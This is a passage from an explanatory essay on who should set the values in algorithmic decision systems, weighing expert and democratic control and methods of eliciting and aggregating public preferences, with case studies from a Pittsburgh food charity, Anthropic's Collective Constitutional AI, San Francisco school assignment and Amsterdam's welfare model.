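In a predictive system, however, most of the consistency comes from the software. The program applies a 4:1 ratio in the same way to all 1,000 tenants, whoever set it. The council could avoid frequent changes by fixing the ratio for three years. Experts also disagree about many of these choices. Hedden thinks that equal error rates have nothing to do with fairness, while Hellman thinks that a difference in error rates can be a sign of unfairness. A policy can also be consistent but wrong. The American health program that used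 spending as a measure of need applied the same rule to everyone, and underestimated how ill Black patients were across the country.

The argument from self-interest is better. Tenants and landlords both gain from a list that suits them, whereas a statistician from another city isn't seeking an appointment or owed any rent. This is an advantage over a vote among the interested parties. But an elected council, or a panel of residents with no stake in the result, has the same advantage, so the argument doesn't favor experts in particular.

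Technical staff also have interests. A contractor wants the office to renew the contract, a researcher wants a result worth publishing, and nearly any team would prefer a target variable that is already in the files. A company that sells risk scores to courts has a reason to favour whichever definition of fairness its scores meet. Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that specialists in ethics have biases that disadvantage certain groups, and that members of those groups would be less likely to disadvantage themselves. They add that critics of expert choice have to estimate the size of this risk and show that a democratic procedure avoids it. Defenders of expert choice will reply by citing votes, such as the Brexit referendum, in which they think people acted against their own interests.

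### Mistakes that continue during consultation

Consultation takes time, and the housing office keeps making mistakes until the consultation ends. If the office now draws names at random, its 100 appointments reach about 20 tenants who would otherwise lose their homes, while the model would reach 70. Delaying the model by one round of appointments would therefore mean missing about 50 more of these tenants. Consulting residents about how to divide the appointments between the districts could not make up for that, since both divisions they might choose reach 70.

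The office can avoid most of this loss by starting with a provisional setting and changing it later. The argument about delay is a strong objection to requiring everyone to agree before anything happens, but a weak one to holding a public review after six months. It is also weaker where the system can do serious harm. A court that rushes to adopt a bad score may jail people it would otherwise have released, although waiting leaves in place any mistakes its judges already make.

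A later review may also come too late for the largest choices. Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues in *How to really democratize AI* that the public should have input before governments sign contracts with technology companies. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria, which Zimmermann thinks obscure its origin. Once a state has bought such a system, it can still adjust a cut-off fairly easily, but it will be much slower to reconsider having the system at all.

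On cost, Davies and Tennison reply that even a tiny fraction of what companies spend on developing AI would pay for quick public input. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes are cheaper for companies than complying late with regulation, being forced to reorganise under competition law, or losing market value when the public loses trust. This comparison depends on how likely those outcomes are, and a company that expects none of them has little reason to pay for democratic processes.

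### Rule by the knowledgeable

These arguments all concern particular weaknesses of participation. The political philosopher Jason Brennan makes a more general case in *Against Democracy* (2016), starting from juries. If a jury ignores or misunderstands the evidence, it seems wrong to enforce the verdict, because the state would be using force against someone based on an incompetent decision. Brennan argues that elections are similar, because voters impose their choices on everyone, and everyone has a right to competence and good faith from those who hold power over them. He thinks that if giving knowledgeable people more political power produced better government, we should prefer it to democracy. On this reasoning, a panel that misunderstood false negatives should not decide how many of them tenants must accept.

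David Estlund had already identified a gap in arguments of this type in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to give orders to the rest, and he calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what you should eat but has no right to make you eat it. Estlund holds that political authority has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Any test of expertise, such as a university degree, might also select people who share a bias that nobody has noticed.

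Brennan agrees that knowledge alone gives nobody authority, and claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from holding it. This avoids Estlund's fallacy, but the argument then depends on who is competent at the choice in question. Technical staff are usually the best judges of how many tenants a cut-off of 20% will miss, but nothing in their training makes them better than a housing adviser, a councillor or a tenant at judging how bad it is to miss one. Brennan's principle would sometimes disqualify the technical staff if applied consistently.

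Another argument is that a crowd can know more than the experts. Steingrüber and Baum discuss the version that rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose people vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The following figures come from applying the theorem to groups of different sizes.

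| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 specialists | 70% | 92% |
| 101 residents | 60% | 98% |
| 101 residents | 40% | 2% |

A large group of fairly well-informed residents is more likely to be right than a small group of specialists, but if residents are more often wrong than right, their majority is even more likely to be wrong than a single resident. The theorem also assumes that residents judge independently. If all 101 residents rely on the same leaflet, one misleading sentence could push most of them the same way. Steingrüber and Baum note that theorists have weakened these assumptions, but that supporters would still have to show that the weaker versions hold in a particular case. They also point out that experts could vote among themselves, and that the theorem assumes a correct answer. Many people support democratic procedures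 because they doubt that questions of value have one, or that anyone can be sure of it.

Steingrüber and Baum regard that doubt as the main reason to want a democratic procedure. If we knew that equal recall was the right fairness criterion, the housing office could justify using it by showing people the proof. Since we don't, the office needs some other justification, which the consent or participation of the people affected is supposed to provide.

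Experts might be able to fill this gap without a vote. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. A decision-maker scores each option under every plausible moral view, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is correct, and picks the option with the highest total.

To see how it works, take two ways of dividing the housing office's appointments, 60 for the north and 40 for the south, or 50 for each. One view favours an equal chance of help for every tenant in trouble, and gives the first division 10 points and the second 6. The other view favours equal treatment of the districts, and gives them 2 and 10. (The scores are invented.) A specialist who gives the first view a 60% chance of being right gets these totals:

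60 / 40 division: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

50 / 50 division: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6

The rule picks the 50/50 division, even though the specialist thinks the other view is more likely to be right. But a specialist with 70% confidence in the first view would get 7.6 for the 60/40 division and 7.2 for the 50/50 one, and would choose 60/40. The rule usefully makes the reasoning explicit, but it doesn't determine whose confidence to use or how to score the options, so the city still needs a reason to rely on one specialist's numbers.

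Democratic procedures have a similar weakness. A vote needs rules about who may take part and how to count the votes, and Steingrüber and Baum observe that some of the people affected could reasonably reject those rules. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on very general principles, leaving somebody to fill in the details without everyone's agreement. They conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own.

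### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich makes five objections to broad and direct participation in decisions about AI, but doesn't argue that experts should rule. Someone who wants elected bodies to choose could accept all five.

The first argument is that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create a demand for legitimation that participation would meet. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out the reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes time and money and may lead to less well-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It is justified where power is coercive, pervasively affects people's lives, or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI brings nothing new on any of these counts. AI is coercive only in areas such as courts and government, which were already coercive. Its pervasive effects come from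 underlying social structures, and it neither creates nor extends people's involvement in systems of cooperation.

Maas and Moreno Inglés dispute the claims about coercion and pervasive effects. They argue that AI is now so embedded in medicine, finance and justice that people can't opt out of it, which they consider coercion in a broader sense. They also deny that anyone can separate a technology's effects from those of the society around it, because whoever defines "fair" for a system affects how well different groups do.

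The second of these replies is convincing, but the broader sense of coercion seems too wide, because it would also cover electricity and banking, which people can't really opt out of either. Steingrüber and Baum's test, whether people can easily go elsewhere, is more useful. A digital assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce a user who can buy some in a shop, but it would if such assistants became the only practical way to shop. A tenant in arrears can't ask another city for an appointment, and a defendant can't choose a court that uses a different risk score.

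For public agencies, this objection does not remove the need for legitimacy. On Himmelreich's own account, courts and governments were coercive before they used AI, so they already owed people a justification. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which discusses automated decisions generally, holds that power over people's jobs, welfare, health care and liberty needs legitimation, but not always by the methods that legitimate a state, because the right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process is. The objection is stronger against holding a public assembly on a shop's recommendations.

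Himmelreich next objects that democratising AI would duplicate existing governance. The housing office answers to the city council, tenants can go to court, and regulators enforce data protection law. A separate citizens' assembly on algorithms might repeat their work or contradict it. This is a strong argument against creating new bodies where existing ones could do the job, but the existing ones may never see the choices. A council can vote for "a system to prevent evictions" without learning that somebody then picked court orders as the target and 4:1 as the error-cost ratio. The council could put both choices on its agenda without any new institution, and doing so would fit Himmelreich's proposal to make administration more democratic.

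The third objection is that participation uses up resources and so leads to injustice. If consultation took 50 hours of the housing advisers' time, the office could see 50 tenants instead of 100 and would reach 40 true cases instead of 70, so 30 households would miss out because others were consulted. People with free evenings would also have more influence than those with two jobs or small children. Both problems depend on how the city organises the consultation. It could fund the work from the software budget, choose participants by lot, and pay them. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation takes a lot of resources and don't want everybody involved, but they think involving representative groups is worth it. It may well not be worth it for a small system with mild effects.

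Himmelreich also argues that participation is morally short-sighted because the public overlooks some problems and creates others. A public meeting about the housing office's list would probably spend a long time on fairness between districts, and might never mention lodgers without a contract, who would have no obvious reason to attend. Experts also overlook things, as the makers of the health program did. If the public and the experts tend to miss different things, that is a reason to hear from both. It is also a good reason not to treat a popular vote as final when it affects anyone's rights, such as a tenant's right to appeal.

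The last of the five objections is the most fundamental. Campaigners often want to democratise AI because it has treated some groups unjustly, but Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong response to that, in theory and in practice. Maas and Moreno Inglés report Himmelreich's view that democracy is poorly suited to correcting injustice and oppression. A majority can vote for an unjust system. Researchers found the bias in the health program because they obtained its data, and the remedy was a better target variable. An audit is a better remedy than an assembly if a campaigner's only complaint is that a system has a biased target.

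Wielinga and Buijsman argue, though, that shutting people out of decisions about their own lives is itself an injustice, and that correcting the target doesn't remove it. An audit can't resolve a welfare recipient's objection to having had no say. Both arguments seem right about the injustice they describe, so Himmelreich's objection succeeds against participation as a remedy for technical bias but not as a remedy for exclusion.

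Even then, participation helps only if it gives people some power. Maas and Moreno Inglés use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, the ladder of participation. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into agreeing and give them no influence. In the middle, officials inform people or ask for their opinions but need not act on them, which Arnstein regarded as tokenism. At the top, citizens share the decision, receive delegated authority or control the whole process. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would include the power to refuse a system, which organisers rarely offer. They agree with Himmelreich that the debate has relied too heavily on participation, and look to regulation, outside audits and different forms of ownership to shift power away from developers.

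Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also defend democratic control. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, they identify eight "traps", sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, and that people still disagree about what it means and whether it is desirable. They conclude only that nobody should reject it prematurely.

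In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann responds to the doubt that democracies decide badly because they are slow, polarised, open to misinformation and prone to ignore experts. Zimmermann admits these faults but considers control by company boards worse, and would rather strengthen the journalists and activists who help the public to judge. This answers people who would leave AI to technology companies. It is a weaker argument against letting publicly employed statisticians set a hospital's cut-off, because they are not trying to make a profit and a minister can overrule them.

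The other doubt is that democratic control is impossible, since a few firms dominate the technology and most people, including many elected officials, don't understand it. Zimmermann replies that this pessimism is self-fulfilling, because power stays where it is if the public does nothing. Besides, when a public agency commissions its own model, the agency is the decision-maker, not a dominant firm. A city council that can't control how a large company trains its chatbots can still refuse to pay for a housing list until someone explains what the list predicts.

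## Methods for turning people's judgements into an algorithm

Suppose the city council wants residents to set the housing office's error-cost ratio and fairness criterion. The program needs a number and a rule that it can apply to 1,000 tenants, and few residents have either in mind. Somebody has to find out what each resident judges best (elicitation) and then combine the answers into one rule (aggregation). The methods chosen for these steps can change the result even if residents' judgements stay the same.

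### Inferring weights from choices

In a paired comparison, researchers repeatedly ask people to pick the better of two options, then work out from the answers how much weight each person gives to each consideration. This is easier than stating the weights directly. Most people would struggle to say, for example, how many wasted appointments are as bad as one missed tenant.

The options people choose between can be whole patterns of error. If the housing office sees 100 tenants, it misses 130 true cases and wastes 30 appointments. If it sees 200, it misses 90 true cases and wastes 90 appointments. A resident who prefers the second pattern accepts 60 more wasted appointments to reach 40 more true cases, so this resident thinks a missed case is at least 1.5 times as bad as a wasted appointment. The resident then compares seeing 200 tenants with seeing 400, which reaches another 50 true cases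 and wastes another 150 appointments. If the resident prefers to stop at 200, they think a missed case is at most three times as bad. The two answers place the ratio between 1.5 and 3 without the resident having to name one.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tests whether choosing each question with an algorithm reveals people's preferences better than asking random questions. Participants recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks compared policies, based on British data, for deciding which COVID-19 patients should have priority.

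The options can also be individual cases. Suppose a resident sees pairs of tenants, described by their number of children and months of arrears, and says which should get the appointment. The usual model gives each tenant a score,

score = *a* × children + *b* × months of arrears,

and assumes that the resident tends to pick the higher score but sometimes doesn't. In one common version, the chance of picking the first tenant is Φ(*d*), where *d* is the first tenant's score minus the second's, and Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. The program finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the resident's actual answers most probable. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, a tenant with two children and three months of arrears scores 1.3, and a tenant with no children and eight months of arrears scores 0.8. The difference is 0.5, so the model expects this resident to choose the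 first tenant 69% of the time.

Another approach is to watch people make real decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied how to infer from a series of yes-or-no decisions how much worse somebody considers one kind of error than the other. If an adviser offers appointments to tenants with a 25% risk of losing their home but not to those with a 20% risk, the adviser's cut-off lies between the two. This implies that the adviser considers missing a tenant who would lose a home three to four times as bad as giving an appointment to one who would keep it. Only uncertain cases are informative, because every adviser would help a tenant who was certain to lose a home and pass over one who was certain to keep it. Laidlaw and Russell proved that, for an adviser who decides consistently, halving the margin of error takes about twice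 as many decisions, and more if few cases fall near the cut-off.

They prefer observation partly because people may judge a described choice differently from one they face in practice. But researchers can observe only people who already make the decisions, so they could learn an adviser's ratio this way but not a tenant's.

### Combining answers that conflict

Once researchers know what each person prefers, they still need a rule for combining those preferences. Majority voting is the obvious one, but it can fail when there are three or more options. For example, 100 people might rank three fairness criteria for the housing office as follows.

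| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 40 | Equal recall | Equal selection rates | Equal precision |
| Advisers | 35 | Equal precision | Equal recall | Equal selection rates |
| Other residents | 25 | Equal selection rates | Equal precision | Equal recall |

Equal recall beats equal selection rates by 75 votes to 25, and equal selection rates beat equal precision by 65 to 35. But equal precision beats equal recall by 60 to 40, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever criterion the office adopts, most voters would prefer one of the others. If the chair of a meeting put two criteria to a vote and then set the winner against the third, the third would always win, so the chair would decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

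The Borda count avoids the circle by using the whole ranking. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Equal recall gets 40 × 2 + 35 × 1 = 115 points, equal precision gets 95 and equal selection rates get 90, so equal recall wins.

This answer is definite, but removing a losing option can change it. If the city's lawyers ruled out equal selection rates, which came last, equal precision would beat equal recall by 60 points to 40, although nobody had changed their mind about those two. Voters can also gain by misreporting their views. If the 25 other residents pretended that equal precision was their first choice and equal selection rates their second, equal precision would win by 120 points to 115, and they would avoid the criterion they liked least.

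No rule removes every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all four of these modest conditions: it never produces a circle, it respects unanimous preferences, it compares two options using only people's views of those two, and it does not let one person dictate the result. The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the lawyers' intervention shows.

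Error-cost ratios are easier to combine because they can be ordered from low to high. Suppose the tenants want a ratio of 4:1, the advisers 2:1 and the other residents 1:1, and each voter prefers ratios closer to their own. The middle voter is an adviser, and 2:1 beats 4:1 by 60 votes to 40 and 1:1 by 75 to 25. The same reasoning applies to the number of appointments. A council could reasonably use the middle answer for these settings, but it would need a more careful procedure for choosing a fairness criterion.

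The middle answer won't satisfy everyone. At 2:1 the office sees 200 tenants, but it would see 400 at the tenants' ratio and 100 at the other residents' ratio. If each group accepts only its own list, no loss function suits them all, because no ratio produces all three lists. Ng and Imbens describe a similar difficulty at Amazon, where stakeholders in one business may disagree about how much investment a dollar of revenue is worth. Their method shows the results of each trade-off, but they concede that people who see these results may still disagree about which trade-off to adopt.

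Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, assume that stakeholders' interests will conflict. Their system gives each stakeholder a function that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. It then tries several compromise rules from fields such as game theory and welfare economics. These rules can lead to different choices. For example, tenants might score lists of 100, 200 and 400 names at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, while the finance department scores them at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Choosing the highest total score gives the list of 400 names, at 1.2. Maximising the score of the less satisfied party gives the list of 200, because neither side scores it below 0.5.

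The system picks the rule that does best on measures its user has specified, such as accuracy and fairness. This is useful for comparing rules, but it moves the political choice to whoever specifies the measures. Vineis and colleagues also allow the people running the system to synthesise stakeholders' scores instead of collecting them. A housing office that did this would get a mathematical compromise between its own guesses about what tenants and landlords want.

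### Sharing out donated food in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues report using paired comparison and the Borda count together at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. It finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and a dispatcher might handle over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to share the food more evenly, but sending it to needier places might mean longer drives. The researchers asked the people involved to settle this trade-off.

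The work took a year and began with 23 participants: three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that they knew little about how it operated. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who reported their education had a university degree.

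Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. These differed in the travel time from the donor, the number of clients, the poverty, income and access to fresh food in their neighbourhoods, and how recently and how often they had received donations. The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews and for which good data existed. A program then inferred each participant's weights with the bell-curve model described above.

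Most participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Fifteen people stayed to the end and saw both of their models as graphs, without being told which was which. Ten preferred the model the program had learned from their choices, and five preferred their own rule. One participant kept the handwritten rule even though it matched only 76% of their answers to new questions, while the learned model matched 90%. This participant thought that a policy should follow from principles, not from reactions to particular cases.

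For each donation, all 23 models ranked the available recipients and the Borda count combined the rankings. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought influence should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were only three staff members, each had about five times the voting power of someone from a recipient organisation. A dispatcher would see the 12 highest-ranked recipients and make the final choice.

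Lee and colleagues tested the result on records of 1,760 donations from 2018, comparing the algorithm's choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in the number of donations (0 = all equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
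| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. The feared trade-off between need and distance didn't appear here, presumably because the dispatchers had been working from memory and under pressure.

That also makes it hard to credit participation for the improvement. The study compared the collective algorithm with busy people and with random choice, but not with a simple formula written by the staff or the researchers. Any systematic ranking by distance, need and time since the last donation might have done about as well. The study was also a simulation, and it applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the types of food that a site accepts.

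The effects on the participants are more clearly due to taking part. They considered the process fair, and eight came to view the charity more favourably. Staff members discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. Some volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, which staff had assumed were volunteers' main concern. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

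Lee and colleagues doubt that participants could manipulate this system as easily as voters can manipulate a single Borda count. Each participant builds one model, which then votes on many future donations that nobody can predict, so it is hard to know which false answers would help. They had not tested this, and their participants had little reason to manipulate the system because everyone wanted to favour recipients in greater need and differed mainly over how much. Lee and colleagues recognise that a more polarised group might need public discussion as well as a vote.

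Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes the algorithm the charity got, "Suggested Nonprofits", which the software platform developed after working with Lee and another researcher. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or have not had a donation for a while. The charity's staff had weighted these two factors most heavily in the experiment. The ranking doesn't include poverty or access to food, which the volunteer had worried about. The platform left out data on food insecurity because some of the areas it serves have none. The published description includes no personal models or votes.

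The tool may still have done some good. In *People over algorithms*, Ridge says that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the launch. Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group, and sites chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway. But a real improvement is plausible, because a rule that favours organisations with a long wait should help the least-served sites.

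### Eight modelling decisions on a music website

In WeBuildAI, participants judged recipients, while the researchers chose the type of model and how to test it. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, cite a review of 80 participatory AI projects in which only 10% involved stakeholders in tasks such as choosing models or the facts the models use. In their own study, they asked members of the public to make these decisions.

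The system was hypothetical. It would predict which Americans on low incomes had public health insurance, so that an agency could direct information campaigns at those without it. The researchers identified eight decisions, four about building the model and four about evaluating it:

- which racial and ethnic groups to include in the training data
- whether the model may use race and sex
- whether to group incomes into bands
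- whether to use a simple model or a more complex one that is harder to interpret
- whether to compare groups by recall or by precision
- whether to compare every racial group or only the majority with everyone else
- which part of the population to test the model on
- whether to leave any group excluded from training out of the test as well

Together, these options produce 16,352 possible models and 48 ways of evaluating each one. The researchers built all the models and calculated all 784,896 results, so they could see which results people's choices produced.

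Participants came through a website that runs scientific studies about music. They first played a game in which they guessed whether AI had written a piece of music. They then read a short explanation of each decision and chose an option, though they could also say that they did not understand, decline to answer or suggest something else. Over 20 days, 517 unpaid participants from many countries, mostly Western ones, answered at least one question.

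People agreed on some decisions far more than others. About half chose to include every racial group, out of 511 possible combinations of groups. The most popular evaluation method was to test the model on the whole population and compare every group. These choices are better than much professional practice. Simson and colleagues cite an earlier review of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data, 53 of which had reduced race to two categories by leaving groups out or merging them. The most popular model was also close to the Pareto frontier for accuracy and fairness.

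The participants split almost exactly in half between recall and precision. People who said they knew more about AI did not lean either way, though they suggested alternatives more often. The even split may mean that the public is as divided over fairness criteria as the philosophers are, or that participants didn't understand the question and picked at random. The study didn't test understanding, so it can't rule out the second explanation. For each description, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, but in the surveys by Saha and colleagues, people's confidence that they understood a fairness rule was unrelated to whether they did.

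The second most popular answer on racial groups was to train the model only on data about white people. Simson and colleagues had included this option to draw attention to a bad practice, and they suspect that their introductory text may have encouraged people to choose it. Still, a council that promised to adopt whatever the public chose would have to consider what to do if such an answer came first. Simson and colleagues warn against a "tyranny of the majority" and against relying on public input alone. They also used a convenience sample of people whom the system would never affect, so the study shows that ordinary people can give sensible answers to such questions, but it does not show what the public thinks.

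### Public input at AI companies

General-purpose chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale, because one company's principles shape the answers that very many people receive. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at companies developing AI and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, mostly before public interest in chatbots took off. The interviewees generally approved of public participation but could describe few examples of it. When companies consulted outsiders, they usually asked specialists. Nobody had clear responsibility for public participation, and working on it brought few rewards.

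The participants had no power to decide anything. One employee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from them. Groves and colleagues also found that participation was harder for general-purpose models than for products with a definite use, because it is difficult to ask people about the effects of something with almost unlimited uses. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and the interviewees were interested in participation, so other teams may have done even less of it.

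Later in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with broad support across groups with different opinions, and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. In this kind of training, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, then learns to prefer answers that fit them better.

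Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared the model trained on the public's principles with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and users found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable, but weaker evidence of public control, because the organisers decided which statements to keep and how to turn them into principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

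In August 2025 OpenAI reported a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. Their preferences mostly matched what the document implied. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages but declined some of the changes that the responses suggested. Participants therefore influenced the text, unlike those in most of the work that Groves and colleagues heard about, but the company still decided which disagreements to act on.

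### Answers that change with the question

All these methods assume that people already have judgements for researchers to find, but people sometimes form them while answering. In the food study, some participants felt they had applied their own rules inconsistently, especially in the first few comparisons. One volunteer favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others, then decided while writing a scoring rule that size should not matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

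The bell-curve model allows for some inconsistency. If a resident has a 69% chance of choosing one tenant over another, the model predicts that the resident will give different answers about 43% of the time when asked the same question twice. It treats these differences as random variation around fixed weights, which averages out over more questions. But the volunteer's view of size had changed, and averaging the early and later answers would have produced a weight the volunteer never held. Researchers therefore need to know whether a changed answer is a slip or a change of mind, and they can find out only by asking.

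The priorities people express can also depend on how they are asked. When comparing pairs of recipients, one of the charity's staff gave most weight to travel time, because the pairs brought real deliveries to mind. When the same person wrote a scoring rule, income and poverty came first. The employee eventually chose the model based on the pairs because it was closer to what mattered in practice, but said the other was appealing because it encouraged thinking beyond daily operations. Other participants found that the comparisons stirred their emotions and that the scoring felt "robotic". Neither method is clearly more accurate. A council might use paired cases to learn what residents would do with a limited number of appointments, or ask for rules to learn what they think the office should aim for. Using both methods and discussing the differences, as Lee and colleagues did, is safer than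 relying on one.

Discussion can also give people information they lacked. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, two of which have long disagreed. Social choice theory, from which the Borda count comes, combines people's preferences mathematically. Supporters of deliberation object that this ignores how people learn and change their views, so they bring small groups together with experts to weigh the arguments first. Deliberation seems right for fairness criteria, which most residents will never have thought about. A survey is cheaper and may be enough where people already have firm views.

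### Options that nobody offered

A more basic objection applies even to stable, well-informed answers. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that people who rank a fixed set of options have no way to say that the set itself is wrong. Their example is the system that assigned children to public schools in San Francisco from 2011. Families ranked their choices from all 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm, which did not use machine learning, satisfied as many of these preferences as school capacity and priority rules allowed. The district hoped for fairer access and more diverse classrooms, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

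Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents, studied the district's documents and identified three assumptions behind the system: that families have settled preferences among the schools, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their needs, and that combining the preferences produces what is best for everyone.

The first assumption failed because researching schools took a lot of time, and parents relied heavily on what other parents told them. Well-off white parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools, which tended to have more pupils like their own children. Many parents struggled to write a list but then firmly defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests.

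The second failed because families given the same list of schools did not have the same options. Parents with no car and no school bus could not easily send their children to a school across the city. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods so that children could get a good education without leaving their communities, a request that parents could not make by ranking schools.

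The third assumption failed too, because the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those children got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. An algorithm that satisfied preferences better would not have solved either problem.

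School choice differs from the housing office's problem because parents were choosing for their own children. The food charity instead asked its participants who ought to receive a donation. People answering that sort of question can set their own interests aside, so there is less reason to expect their combined answers to reproduce existing inequalities. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where participants have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the food study's approach as an example.

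Their point about fixed options still applies to both cases. Participants in the food study could weight only the factors that the researchers had listed. Residents who chose between equal recall and equal precision for the housing office could not use the ballot to ask for more advisers, a different target variable or no ranking at all. Delgado and colleagues report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that somebody else has defined. In most of the 80 projects they reviewed, researchers consulted people about particular settings and did not let them make the main decisions. Simson and colleagues provided a box for suggesting alternatives, and a few people made detailed proposals, but other participants could not choose those proposals without another round.

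Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families say how much they value a short journey or a language programme instead of ranking schools by name, which might reduce the influence of a school's reputation. Families could also help set the order of the priority rules. Both changes would give families more to choose from, but somebody would still have to decide which features and rules to list, so Robertson and Salehi want the community to discuss that as well.

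Technical staff could help by showing what a proposal would do. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, presented the San Francisco school district with simulations of a plan to give local children priority over children from under-served neighbourhoods. The simulations showed that the change would hinder fair access, and the policy-makers rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have such tools too, so that they can help decide which proposals to test.

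## Amsterdam's welfare-screening model as a test case

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model to select welfare applications for closer review. The city asked people on welfare for advice, tested the model for bias, tried it on real applicants and then cancelled it. It also gave journalists the code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. As a result, we know a lot about who made the choices in this system and who disagreed with them.

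### A model to replace the first check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

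Amsterdam meant Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. Officials estimated that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the technical staff tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace to the inputs.

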